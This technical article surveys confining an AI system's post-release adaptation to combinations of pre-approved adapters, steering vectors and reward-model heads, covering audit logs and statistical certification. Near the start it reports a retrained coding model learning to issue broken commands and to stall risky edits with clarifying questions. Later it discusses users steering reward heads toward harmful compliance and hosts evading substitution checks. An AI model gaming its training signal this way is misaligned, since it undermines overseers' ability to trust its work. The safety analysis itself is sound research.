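# Restricting an AI system's adaptation after deployment to combinations of pre-approved components

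## What it means to confine adaptation to approved components

Confining adaptation to approved components lets an AI system change after release without retraining. Its developers build and test the components beforehand. After release, they keep the components and the underlying model fixed and change only how strongly each component applies. The system can still adjust to a new user or task, and the people responsible for it can say in advance which forms it may take.

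The idea responds to a weakness of testing before release, which is that a test result describes only one version of a system, and many systems keep changing. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes an extreme case. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, retrains its coding model Composer on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Each cycle adjusts all the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and runs the result through a suite of tests before release. Composer still developed unwanted habits. The training data left out invalid commands, so Composer received no penalty for issuing a broken command on a task it was likely to fail, and it learned to do so. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, which the team caught through monitoring.

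Much milder changes can also weaken safety. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for generative models, tracks what happens when someone fine-tunes a model (trains it further on new data) with no harmful intent. In many cases harmful behaviour returned while output quality held steady or improved, so the usual measures did not reveal the problem. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes a broader problem for models whose weights are public. Testers evaluate one specific version, but its descendants go into use untested, and the gap between the tested version and those in use widens with each generation. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which concerns systems that predict how their surroundings will respond to an action, uses the term "assurance renewal" for the missing step of determining whether an earlier safety claim still holds for a changed system.

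Confined adaptation tries to settle that matter once, before release. The developer freezes the weights of a *base model* and accepts K *approved components* after testing them. Each component has a *coefficient*, a number that sets how strongly it applies. A *setting* is a choice of all K coefficients, and it determines one version of the adapted system. *Where Should Learning Live?* (2026) defines a more general version of this arrangement, an "adaptation protocol", as a declaration of the base model, the permitted kinds of update and the resource budgets, which together determine what may run. The definition covers changes to text (prompts, stored memory) as well as to parameters, and it lists the permitted pairs of the two separately, so a prompt and a parameter change can each be admissible while the pair is not. Much of the difficulty with approved components likewise comes from combinations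 that are unacceptable even though each part is acceptable alone.

### Outputs, activations and weights

Mixing can happen at three places in a neural network, and a coefficient means something different at each.

At the output, the components are *prediction heads*: small output layers on a shared network, each of which gives its own answer to the same input x. The combined answer is

f(x) = Σ wₖfₖ(x),

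where fₖ is the k-th head, wₖ its coefficient, and Σ the sum over all K heads. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, use this formula to fit a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would prefer them, to an individual user. Every head has finished its work before the mixing starts.

Further inside the network, the component is a *steering vector*, a direction added to the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while the model runs. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) writes the simplest version as

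h′ = h + αv,

with h the activations at one layer, v the vector and α its coefficient. An early recipe for finding v, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), runs the model on two contrasting prompts, records the activations at the chosen layer each time and takes the difference. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, give "Love" and "Hate" as such a pair. With several vectors the sum becomes h + Σ αₖvₖ, and all the later layers then work on the shifted activations.

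The third place is the weights themselves. A *LoRA adapter* is a small update to a frozen weight matrix W₀:

W = W₀ + BA.

B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide, so their product has low rank, which means that it changes the layer's output along only a few independent directions. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found that a rank of one or two could suffice in the language model GPT-3, where the full rank was 12,288. An operator can subtract one adapter and add another in a moment, or apply several at once with coefficients: W₀ + Σ cₖBₖAₖ. A *model soup* goes further and averages all the weights θ of several fine-tuned models into a single model,

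θ = (1/K) Σ θₖ,

or uses unequal coefficients that still sum to one. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, point to the practical attraction. A soup costs no more to run than one model, whereas averaging the outputs of K models means running all K.

Averaging two models' weights can give a different result from averaging their outputs. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a number a and then by a number b. One model has a = 2 and b = 0, and another has a = 0 and b = 2. Both models always output zero, so the average of their outputs is also zero. But averaging their weights gives a = 1 and b = 1, a network that returns its input unchanged. Merging two components can therefore produce behavior that neither has. Large models fine-tuned from the same starting point usually average much more smoothly. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng,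 2026) explains that their weights tend to lie in one region of low error, and the straight line between them stays inside it. However, that error is measured only on particular tasks, so it doesn't establish what the averaged model does on other inputs.

### Span, convex hull and coverage failure

Suppose two heads score the same three inputs, with head A giving the scores (1, 0, 1) and head B giving (0, 1, 1). Combining them with coefficients a and b gives (a, b, a + b), so the coefficients can only reach versions of the system whose third score is the sum of the first two.

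The *span* is everything reachable with any coefficients, including negative and large ones. Here it contains every triple whose third score equals the sum of the first two. The *convex hull* is the part of the span reachable by weighted averaging, where the coefficients are nonnegative and sum to one. The scores (0.3, 0.7, 1) lie in the hull. The scores (3, −1, 2) lie in the span, with a = 3 and b = −1, but outside the hull. The scores (1, 1, 0) lie outside both, because matching the first two scores requires a = b = 1, which makes the third score 2.

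A *coverage failure* occurs when no permitted setting produces the needed behaviour. If the operator permits only weighted averages, this happens both to a user who needs (3, −1, 2) and to one who needs (1, 1, 0). Permitting a wider range of coefficients would serve the first user, but the second needs a new component, which requires a new approval. Lee and colleagues warn that reweighting cannot recover a target outside the span of their heads. Their own coefficients are never negative and sum to one, so in practice their method can reach only the convex hull of the heads, which is smaller than the span. They accept this limit because a narrower choice is less likely to go wrong when only a few examples are available to guide it.

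The narrower set has another advantage when outputs are mixed. On any input, a weighted average of the heads' scores lies between the lowest and highest score, but a coefficient of 3 or −1 removes that guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't carry over to steering vectors or adapters, where the span describes the reachable changes to activations or weights. Later layers can turn a small change in either into a large change in behaviour. The toy network's unexpected behaviour, for example, occurred at the exact midpoint of the hull. Proving that a certain weight matrix is unreachable also doesn't prove that the behaviour is unreachable, since other weights may produce it too.

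### Approving the parts and approving the settings

If a developer approves five adapters and lets each run at eleven strengths, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, there are 11⁵ = 161,051 possible settings. Testing each adapter alone at full strength covers five of them. Testing all of them at one hour each would take more than eighteen years. Only 50 settings have a single adapter on, while 100,000 have all five on, so most of the untested settings are also the ones least like those tested.

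Whether the results of the five tests apply to the rest depends on how the components interact and whether their effects grow steadily with strength, and neither is safe to assume. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which the success of steering depended heavily on the chosen strength, and in which one fixed coefficient often worked poorly across varied inputs. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, lists a failure mode in which merging several adapters invalidates the assumptions under which testers judged each one safe. There is little direct evidence about interaction. Ostermann and colleagues observe that researchers rarely measure how well adaptations combine, and that combining several LoRA adapters cleanly remains hard.

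Developers can try to build components that don't interfere with each other. *Palette* (2026) describes adapters that relax a model's refusals in particular domains for authorised users. Because the number of possible combinations grows quickly, the method trains one adapter per domain and adds them together as needed. Training pushes each adapter to leave the model's activations almost unchanged on material outside its domain. If that holds, tests of individual adapters carry over to many combinations. But it holds only approximately, and the approximation is likely to be worst for requests that span two domains.

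Confining adaptation to approved components is stricter than letting the system train any small new adapter after release. The looser rule limits the form of a change but places very little limit on its effect. Hu and colleagues note that as the permitted rank rises, LoRA roughly recovers the full range of ordinary fine-tuning. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports that even adapters of rank one, the smallest possible, recovered 73 to 90 per cent of the performance of full fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, with about 0.03 per cent as many trainable parameters. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, also report that low-rank adaptation, like fine-tuning on harmless data, easily degrades a model's trained refusal of harmful requests.

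Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained a language model with 7.6 billion weights by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, but allowed only 13 values to change. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, rose from 76 to 91 per cent. The size of that gain depends on how the untrained model is scored, since it reached 88.2 per cent in another of the paper's comparisons. In that comparison, the average over six maths tests still rose from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent, against 55.2 per cent for training every weight.

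This result is awkward for confined adaptation because the 13 values are coefficients on fixed random matrices, so on paper the method is a frozen base model with a handful of fixed components. But those components were not approved. Nobody had tested what any of the matrices does, alone or in combination, and the training could pick whatever coefficients raised the score. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) then replaced the training with a search over the coefficients, fitting a statistical model to the scores of past trials to choose the next. Across ten models, with up to four coefficients, the search matched or exceeded the gains from reinforcement learning at about 30 per cent of the computation. Having few coefficients therefore does not mean the effect is mild, and anyone who can run the system and score its answers can find the powerful settings with relatively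 little computation. An auditor could presumably run the same search, scoring answers by how harmful they are.

### What an auditor would need to know

An outsider checking such a system after an incident, or on a schedule, would want to know which setting was running, whether the approval permitted it, and what testing it had undergone.

Confined adaptation makes the record unusually easy to keep. A setting of the five adapters above fits in 18 bits, so an operator could log one with every request, along with fingerprints of the base model and the components, whereas each of Cursor's five-hourly versions differs from the last in all its weights. The record has to describe what actually ran, including whether an adapter was mixed in or trained further. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026)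 classifies 48 ways of modifying a trained model, and it puts merging under "parameter composition" but LoRA under "parametric update", the category for changes made by training. The same adapter file can be involved in either kind of change, so the auditor could not tell from an entry that reads "LoRA" which one had occurred.

A log is reliable only if the operator is honest, and checking it from outside is harder. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tests a method for detecting when a host serves a different model from the one it promised. On seven pairs of models, the method caught more than 99.8 per cent of substitutions, with false alarm rates of about 0.6 per cent on programming prompts and 1.2 per cent on general ones. These results do not cover hosts that alter their text generation to evade the check, and they concern swaps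 between whole models, such as two Qwen models of different sizes. Distinguishing an adapter at strength 0.4 from the same adapter at 0.5 would mean detecting a much smaller difference.

One can then look up whether a setting was permitted. The weak point is usually how much that setting was tested, since there are only five tests for 161,051 settings. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends running every proposed change against a frozen set of test scenarios, releasing it gradually and keeping a version to return to. It also considers which earlier certificates and test cases a change invalidates. The hope for confined adaptation is that moving from one permitted setting to another invalidates none of these certificates or test cases, but this needs an argument that covers all the settings together.

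Even a perfect log would show only that the system stayed within its limits, which it could do while failing a user whose need no permitted setting meets. The people running such an approval scheme therefore need to know whether the system is safe at every permitted setting, including untested ones, and how anyone would find out that a user needs behaviour outside the permitted set.

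## Reweighting the heads of a reward model

A reward model with many fixed heads is the simplest working case of confined adaptation. Developers use reward models to train language models and to pick the best of several candidate answers, so reweighting the heads can change which answers the user sees. Lee and colleagues fit such a model to individual users with a method called HyRe (Hypothesis Reweighting), and they published a revised account of it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

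### How the heads come to differ

Lee and colleagues attached 100 small heads to a public reward model with two billion weights. Together the heads add about 550,000 weights, or 0.03 per cent. They trained all the heads together on UltraFeedback, a standard collection of paired answers, without using any record of whose preferences each pair reflected.

Heads that learn from the same data tend to drift towards the same answers. HyRe counteracts this with *prior networks*, small networks with random weights that training never changes. Each head is a sum,

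fₖ(x) = pₖ(x) + tₖ(x),

where pₖ is the fixed random part and tₖ the trained part. The sum has to match the training data, so tₖ learns to cancel pₖ on inputs like those in the data. On less familiar inputs nothing forces them to cancel, and the remainder differs from head to head. Lee and colleagues also experimented with penalising heads for resembling one another, but the penalty could overpower the training data and leave heads that were diverse and inaccurate.

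This origin matters for approval because nobody designed any head for a particular purpose, such as favouring short answers. Testers can therefore learn what a head does only by measuring it.

### From a few labels to a setting

To adapt the model, a user marks the better answer in a few pairs. HyRe counts the errors Lₖ that each head makes on these pairs and sets

wₖ = exp(−Lₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ).

Suppose three heads make 1, 3 and 4 errors. The exponentials are 0.368, 0.050 and 0.018, which sum to 0.436, so the coefficients are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Each further error divides a head's coefficient, relative to the others, by about 2.7.

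Lee and colleagues justify the formula as a generalised form of Bayesian inference. They cite a proof that, given a few basic axioms, this is the only coherent way to update beliefs from a loss function. As examples accumulate, the coefficients concentrate on the best heads in the set, even if none of them is good.

The choice of loss affects accuracy. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, has no upper limit, so a single mislabelled pair can push a good head's coefficient almost to zero. On DoNotAnswer, a set of requests that a model should decline, ten examples gave 71.3 per cent accuracy when HyRe counted errors and 62.3 per cent when it used cross-entropy. The result also depends on the temperature by which the errors are divided. At temperatures of 0.1 or below, nearly all the weight goes to one head and extra examples hardly help, while at 5 or above the coefficients stay close to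 equal. An approval would therefore need to fix the temperature as well as the heads, because the temperature determines how quickly the weight can concentrate on a single head.

### What reweighting gains

The main test is RewardBench, a suite of 27 datasets of paired answers covering chat, safety and reasoning. The original two-billion-weight model chose the better answer in 88.4 per cent of cases. With 100 heads and equal coefficients, the figure fell to 87.1. Setting the coefficients with one labelled example per dataset gave 86.5, five gave 88.5 and ten gave 89.7. Ten examples per dataset is about 270 labels in total, and the coefficients are set separately for each dataset. The other models on the public leaderboard received no such labels, so the comparison favours HyRe.

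Lee and colleagues also used the test answers to find the best possible coefficients, which reached 93.1 per cent. This is the most informative number in the table for anyone approving such a system, because it separates the errors that better coefficients could fix from those they could not. Ten examples recovered 2.6 of the 6 points between equal coefficients and the best ones, and better coefficients could have recovered the rest. The remaining errors, 6.9 per cent, persisted even with the best coefficients, so they reflect coverage failures or doubtful labels. The 93.1 per cent ceiling is probably somewhat optimistic, since the coefficients could fit accidents of the test set.

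The adapted model did worse than the original on the subtler chat comparisons, which the average does not show. The original scored 77.2 per cent, compared with 73.1 for equal coefficients and 74.7 with ten examples. The best coefficients reached 83.4, so the heads could cover these cases, but ten labels were too few to find those coefficients. At eight billion weights the gains were smaller, with scores of 94.0 per cent for equal coefficients, 95.0 with ten examples and 97.2 at best.

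A broader test covered 32 preference datasets, including parts of RewardBench, answers pitched at five levels of education, the preferences of ten invented people (one of them a one-year-old), and Anthropic's collections of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. Lee and colleagues report that accuracy improved by 20 per cent with five pairs per dataset. Because many of the "users" are simulated, the results are good evidence that the heads can distinguish a range of constructed tastes, but weaker evidence that they can distinguish the tastes of real people.

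To test whether better scoring also produces better text, Lee and colleagues had the reward model choose among several summaries of a post that people had already rated. Summaries chosen with equal coefficients won 61.4 per cent of comparisons, against 50 per cent for a random choice. Adapting the coefficients to one example lowered the figure to 60.0 per cent, and adapting them to sixteen raised it to 63.5 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a reward model at all, and adaptation to sixteen examples added about two points.

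### The cost of staying with the approved heads

Anthropic's data make it possible to put a rough price on the restriction. Annotators compared some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and the two goals often conflict. Lee and colleagues compared reweighting with ordinary fine-tuning towards each goal:

| Reward model | Accuracy on helpfulness (%) | Accuracy on harmlessness (%) |
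|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.0 | 52.2 |
| 100 heads, equal coefficients | 66.3 | 50.9 |
| Reweighted for helpfulness | 68.4 | 51.2 |
| Reweighted for harmlessness | 64.2 | 57.7 |
| Fine-tuned for helpfulness | 73.0 | 32.6 |
| Fine-tuned for harmlessness | 32.1 | 73.3 |

Reweighting for harmlessness reaches 57.7 per cent accuracy on harmlessness, almost 16 points below fine-tuning and not far above chance. An operator who needed a dependable judge of harmlessness would have to train a new component. But fine-tuning for harmlessness cuts accuracy on helpfulness to 32.1 per cent, so the model scores the less helpful answer higher about two times in three. Reweighting for harmlessness lowers accuracy on helpfulness by only 2.1 points. Lee and colleagues say that when they reweight for one goal, accuracy on the other holds steady or improves slightly, but this is true only when they reweight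 for helpfulness.

The 16-point gap is an upper estimate of how much the restriction itself lowers performance. Fine-tuning used whole training sets while reweighting used a small number of examples, so poorly chosen coefficients may explain part of the gap. A ceiling like the one for RewardBench would separate the two causes, but the comparison does not include one.

The smaller side effects have a partial explanation in the arithmetic of averaging. For two answers A and B, the adapted model's preference is

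f(A) − f(B) = Σ wₖ [fₖ(A) − fₖ(B)].

If every head scores A above B, every term in brackets is positive. Since no coefficient is negative, every permitted setting also scores A above B. A tester can therefore run the heads on a set of pairs before release and list the pairs on which they all agree. Reweighting cannot reverse these rankings, whatever examples a user provides, whereas fine-tuning can reverse any of them. The list also identifies coverage failures in advance, because no permitted setting can match a user who prefers B on one of these pairs.

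### Where reweighting gained nothing

WILDS is a collection of benchmarks whose test data come from different places, times or groups than the training data. Reweighting made essentially no difference on four of them, each of which has its own measure of success. The score stayed at 58.1 for online comments, 54.2 for Amazon reviews and 32.8 for satellite images, and rose from 30.9 to 31.0 for wildlife camera photographs.

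Lee and colleagues suggest that these shifts are structural and have little to do with differences in preference, so the heads may not be diverse enough to cover the behaviour needed. Elsewhere in the paper, they offer another hypothesis, that some of the new data may leave no more room for interpretation than the training data did. In that case, having different heads would help little, and the equal average might already be about as good as any other setting. An operator would need to add a new component to fix a coverage failure, but would not need to change anything if the equal average were already adequate.

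Results for other methods on the same benchmarks help distinguish a coverage failure from a lack of room for improvement. A method that used group labels during training reached 75.3 on the comments, and another method reached 42.8 on the satellite images. Much better performance was therefore possible on both, which is consistent with a coverage failure. On the Amazon reviews, the best competing method scored 54.7, only half a point higher, so there was little for any method to gain.

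If all the heads collapse into one function f, coverage disappears, because the weighted average is f Σ wₖ = f and no number of examples will change the model's answers. Lee and colleagues rely on the prior networks to prevent collapse but have no general guarantee against it. Operators can at least measure how often the heads disagree. Across 21 RewardBench datasets, a head disagreed with the combined model on about 19 per cent of pairs on average, ranging from 13 per cent on some programming tasks to 28 per cent on one set of deliberately misleading answers. Because disagreement varies this much with the material, operators should measure it on inputs from the people the system will serve.

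### Why the coefficients cannot reveal a poor fit

Suppose two users each label 20 pairs, and HyRe uses the labels to weight three heads. For one user the heads make 1, 3 and 4 errors, so they are right 95, 85 and 80 per cent of the time. For the other they make 11, 13 and 14 errors, so all three do worse than a coin toss. HyRe gives both users the same coefficients of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

The reason is that adding the same loss c to every head multiplies every exponential by the same factor,

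exp(−(Lₖ + c)) = exp(−c) · exp(−Lₖ),

and this factor cancels when the formula divides by the sum. The coefficients record how the heads compare with one another and carry no information about whether any of them fits. A log that holds only coefficients would show two equally decisive adaptations, one of which had failed completely.

Nearly equal weights are just as ambiguous. On RewardBench's C++ programming pairs, no head held more than 1.5 per cent of the total weight after 20 examples, since the heads mostly agreed about which code was correct. The weights would also be nearly equal if all the heads failed equally often.

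An operator therefore has to log the absolute loss as well. That loss can be misleadingly low if it is computed on the same examples used to choose the coefficients, because with many heads and few examples some head will do well by luck. If 100 heads guessed independently on ten pairs, the chance that at least one got nine or more right would be about two in three. Real heads resemble one another, which lowers the chance, but the problem remains. It is safer to hold back some of the user's labelled pairs and record the adapted model's accuracy on those. Low accuracy would be a reason to look for a coverage failure, although inconsistent labels or a badly chosen setting could also cause it. Robotics researchers have developed an absolute measure of fit, called situational confidence, for a similar purpose.

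### Harmful examples and what a log can show

Lee and colleagues warn that users could steer the model towards harmful preferences through the adaptation examples they supply. Their measurements suggest that restricting adaptation to approved heads gives limited protection. One part of RewardBench tests whether a reward model scores a refusal higher than an answer that complies with an offensive request. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst heads was 100 percentage points, so at least one head always scored the refusal higher and at least one never did. For dangerous requests, the gap was 93 points.

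A head that always prefers compliance is an approved component, and a few harmful examples could give it most of the weight. Suppose the other 99 heads disagreed with every harmful example. Five such examples would give the compliant head a coefficient of about 0.60, and ten would give it more than 0.99. In practice, many heads would agree with some of the examples and share the weight, so it would be less concentrated on the compliant head.

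Harmful examples may not need to be in the majority either. Lee and colleagues mixed examples from a maths dataset with examples of harmless requests that a model should answer. Accuracy on maths was 72.6 per cent when none of the examples concerned maths, 98.9 per cent when a tenth did and 99.7 per cent when all did. They present this as robustness to mixed feedback, which it is for an honest user, but a small share of harmful examples might take effect in the same way if the remaining examples did little to distinguish between heads.

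The obvious precaution is to test each head alone, which takes 100 tests, and remove those that fail. Each permitted setting is a weighted average of the heads, so if every remaining head scores the refusal higher than the other response in a given pair, every permitted setting does too. This assurance covers only the pairs tested, and each removal narrows the range of users the model can serve.

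Lee and colleagues recommend filtering the examples for harmful content and limiting the kinds of feedback that users can give. They also point out that the coefficients and examples are explicit, so an operator can log and audit both. Keeping the examples is especially useful because an auditor with the same heads can use them to recompute the coefficients and check the log. However, it also means storing a record of what each user preferred.

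The paper also proposes HyRe for medical models that regulators have frozen, where any change to the parameters would require recertification. The closest evidence comes from a fifth WILDS benchmark, in which a model looks for tumours in tissue images from different hospitals. Reweighting raised accuracy from 71.5 to 75.2 per cent. With four or eight labelled images, it beat fine-tuning, but fine-tuning overtook it as the number of images grew. A new coefficient changes the model's output but leaves every trained weight the same, so whether it would require recertification depends on the rules for medical devices.

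### Personal reward models with a fixed basis

Other groups also build personal reward models as weighted sums of shared functions, but they learn these functions, or *basis*, from data that record who made each judgement. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) freeze the basis after training and fit a new user's coefficients by logistic regression, which permits negative values. They tested this on simulated people who each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length. With ten examples per person, the model predicted about 70 per cent of preferences correctly. Reweighting functions learned without rater identities did no better than using a single shared model. This is some evidence against HyRe, which also learns its heads without rater identities, although the functions in this comparison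 came from an ordinary reward model with no prior networks to keep them diverse.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, reduce the number of labels needed by asking each user the questions that would most reduce uncertainty about the coefficients. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. In a trial, 28 volunteers each answered 15 questions and then preferred the personalized responses to GPT-4o's defaults 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 57 to 77). The trial is small but encouraging, and it is one of the few tests with real people.

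Allowing negative coefficients makes a large difference when people have opposite tastes. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) compared their method, which allows negative coefficients, with LoRe, a 2025 method that permits only weighted averages. With one basis function and simulated users who often disagreed, LoRe scored 50.9 per cent, about chance, while their method scored 89.0. LoRe reached 88.8 with two functions, because one can then be the negative of the other. A developer who wants to use only weighted averages can therefore approve a head together with its negative, but there will then no longer be any pair of responses on which all the heads agree.

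Signed coefficients also make the components harder to interpret. Eldagla and colleagues show that mixing the basis functions into a new set and adjusting the coefficients to match leaves every prediction unchanged. A single function in such a basis therefore has no fixed meaning, so labeling its coefficient "conciseness" could mislead an auditor even if the log is exact.

The benefits shrink on real preferences. Eldagla and colleagues split each user's coefficients into a part common to everyone and a personal part, and tested the method on PRISM, which has feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and Community Alignment, which covers 15,000 people in five countries. The personal part gave no reliable benefit on either dataset. On Community Alignment, removing it changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For new users, adapting to five examples lowered accuracy from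 66.6 to 65.4 per cent, and even 50 examples did not beat the shared coefficients. To check that the method could find personal tastes, they planted two opposing preferences in PRISM's real answers, and accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent. The method could still have missed weaker tastes, or tastes that the underlying model represents differently.

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports slightly better results from training the starting coefficients to adapt quickly. On PRISM this method scored 64.9 per cent, against 64.4 for a single shared model and 63.0 for LoRe. Using more than two basis functions brought no clear gain. For the worst-served tenth of users, accuracy was about 38 per cent. Chance explains some of this. If the model were right 65 per cent of the time for everyone, and each person had 15 test pairs, the lowest tenth would still average about 43 per cent.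 Finding the people whom no setting serves well therefore takes more data per person than these datasets usually hold. Some tasks may not need a personal basis. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) describes a ranker that needs no labelled comparisons from the user and matched the best of several personal reward models on three datasets.

Earlier results for LoRe were much higher because of a formatting error in its published code. Eldagla and colleagues found that the code formatted the preferred answer as plain text and the rejected one as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks. The model learned to spot the brackets, and its accuracy on held-out data was about 98 per cent. When they corrected the formatting, accuracy fell to about 59 per cent. The error had also made all the basis functions converge on the same direction. A low absolute loss therefore does not show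 that the components are distinct, and an approver needs to check separately whether they disagree.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) tracks uncertainty about each user by representing the user as a probability distribution. It sets the coefficients by the distance between this distribution and each basis function's own distribution. The paper reports higher accuracy than earlier methods on three benchmarks. But the formula that turns distances into coefficients has the same form as HyRe's, so adding an equal amount to every squared distance leaves the coefficients unchanged. A user far from all the known tastes may therefore receive the same coefficients as one close by, even though the method can represent uncertainty about where a user falls among them.

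Whether the basis covers later users depends heavily on who supplied the training data. Barreto and colleagues prove an error bound that stops improving when the number of raters stays fixed, however many examples each rater provides. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, gives a sharper condition for a system that learns the basis and the users' coefficients together. Together, the users' coefficients must span every direction of reward that could change which answer is best. If they do, and each user has a clear favourite among the possible answers, a simple learner's total loss from poor recommendations stays bounded. If they do not, the loss keeps growing for every learner in a broad class. For example, if none of the training users cares whether an answer cites its sources, the system cannot learn from their judgements how to score citations, and a later user who does care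 may find that no setting reflects that preference.

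## What can be proved about every permitted setting at once

If every head of a reward model ranks one answer above another, every weighted average of the heads does too, so the averages don't need to be tested. For other kinds of components, whether approving each one is enough to approve their mixtures depends on how the system combines them and what counts as a failure.

### When approval of the parts carries over

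The most favourable case is a system that draws one component at random for each task and uses it throughout. If it draws component k with probability wₖ, and that component fails on a share rₖ of tasks, the system's failure rate is exactly

Σ wₖrₖ.

If a system draws one component at random for each task, using the coefficients as probabilities, its failure rate is the weighted average of the components' failure rates. It therefore never exceeds the worst component's rate, whatever the coefficients. This holds only if the draw does not depend on the task. Suppose two components each fail on 10 per cent of tasks, and never on the same ones. A random draw between them also fails on 10 per cent, but a router that looks at the task before choosing could pick the failing component on every task where one of them fails, and so fail on 20 per cent.

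Averaging predictions can do better than drawing at random. Suppose two heads put the probability that an answer is harmful at 0.9 and 0.5, and the answer is in fact harmful. The *Brier loss* is (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The heads' losses are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. Their average prediction is 0.7, and its loss is only 0.09. In general, if p̄ = Σ wₖpₖ is a weighted average of the heads' predictions,

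(p̄ − y)² = Σ wₖ(pₖ − y)² − Σ wₖ(pₖ − p̄)².

The last term measures how much the heads disagree. It is never negative, so the averaged prediction does at least as well as the heads do on average. The same inequality holds for cross-entropy and any other *convex* loss, meaning one whose graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. This guarantee does not hold if a coefficient is negative. For example, coefficients of −1 on the first head and 2 on the second still sum to one, but they give a prediction of 0.1 and a loss of 0.81, more than three times the worse head's.

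Most systems eventually turn a score into a decision, and the loss for a right-or-wrong decision isn't convex. In this example, three heads vote on five items:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | wrong | wrong | right | right | right |
| Head B | right | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| Head C | wrong | right | wrong | right | right |
| Majority | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right |

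In the table, each head is wrong on 40 per cent of the items and the majority vote is wrong on 60 per cent. Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Whether to Adapt*, restate a standard result that a weighted vote errs at most twice as often as a randomly drawn head, because heads with at least half the weight must be wrong whenever the vote is. They also give a second limit, the random head's error rate plus the rate at which it disagrees with the vote. In the table that is 40 plus 20 per cent, which equals the vote's error rate. This second limit is useful when the heads mostly agree, and an operator can measure disagreement without labels.

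An average can also fail when each component succeeds on its own. Suppose one planner steers a robot one metre to the left of a post and another steers it one metre to the right, and the robot hits the post if it passes within half a metre. With coefficient w on the left-hand path, the averaged path passes 2w − 1 metres to the left of the post, so the robot crashes at every w between 0.25 and 0.75. A tester who tried only 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1 would see no collision. Averaging is safe when every point between two acceptable outputs is also acceptable, as with speeds below a limit.

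None of these results covers steering vectors or adapters, whose mixtures still pass through later layers of the network. For those components, someone has to test the settings directly.

### Error bounds for a finite menu

Suppose a tester draws n tasks independently from those the system will meet in use, and runs one setting on all of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that the setting's true failure rate exceeds the observed rate by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). For a menu of M settings, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most M times as large. Making that total equal to a tolerated probability δ gives

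ε = √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

Five adapters, each with eleven possible strengths, allow 161,051 settings. With 10,000 tests and δ = 0.05, the gap is about 2.7 percentage points for all of them at once and 1.2 points for a single setting. Ten adapters would allow about 26 billion settings, but the gap would be only 3.7 points. The gap depends on the logarithm of the number of settings, so permitting many more settings widens it only slightly.

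The formula limits the difference between a setting's observed and true failure rates, but an operator has to run a setting to learn its observed rate. Running all 161,051 settings on 10,000 tasks would take 1.6 billion runs. The operator could instead keep the 10,000 tasks, run each setting on them when a user first needs it, and add 2.7 points to the observed failure rate. This is valid even if the operator has already seen how other settings scored, provided that the developer fixed the menu before drawing the tasks.

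Prediction heads take much less computation to certify, because the tester runs each head only once per task and then computes any average of their predictions by arithmetic. If the loss is convex and lies between 0 and 1, the menu doesn't need to be finite. A bound on each of the K heads carries over to all their weighted averages, so ln K replaces ln M. With five heads and 10,000 tests, the gap is 1.5 points across all of the infinitely many settings.

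A margin of a point or two is no use for a failure that must happen less than once in 10,000 tasks. A different calculation applies if the tests produce no failures at all. A setting with a true failure rate of p or more passes n tests in a row with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−pn). To rule this out for all M settings with confidence 1 − δ, the tester needs

n ≥ (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / p.

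For p = 1 in 10,000 and the same menu, that is about 150,000 tests without a failure, or 30,000 if only one setting is at issue. Even a setting that fails once in 100,000 tasks, which is ten times better than required, has about a 78 per cent chance of failing at least once in 150,000 tests. If it does, the tester would have to run more tests and use a formula that allows a few failures.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

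The menu calculation divides δ equally among the settings, but the developer can divide it in any way chosen before seeing the data. If setting h receives a share P(h), and the shares sum to no more than one, the gap for that setting becomes

√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

Suppose the developer of the five adapters expects most users to need no more than one of them, and reserves half of δ for the 51 settings that use one adapter or none. With 10,000 tests, the gap falls from 2.7 to 2.0 points for those settings and rises only to 2.8 for all the others.

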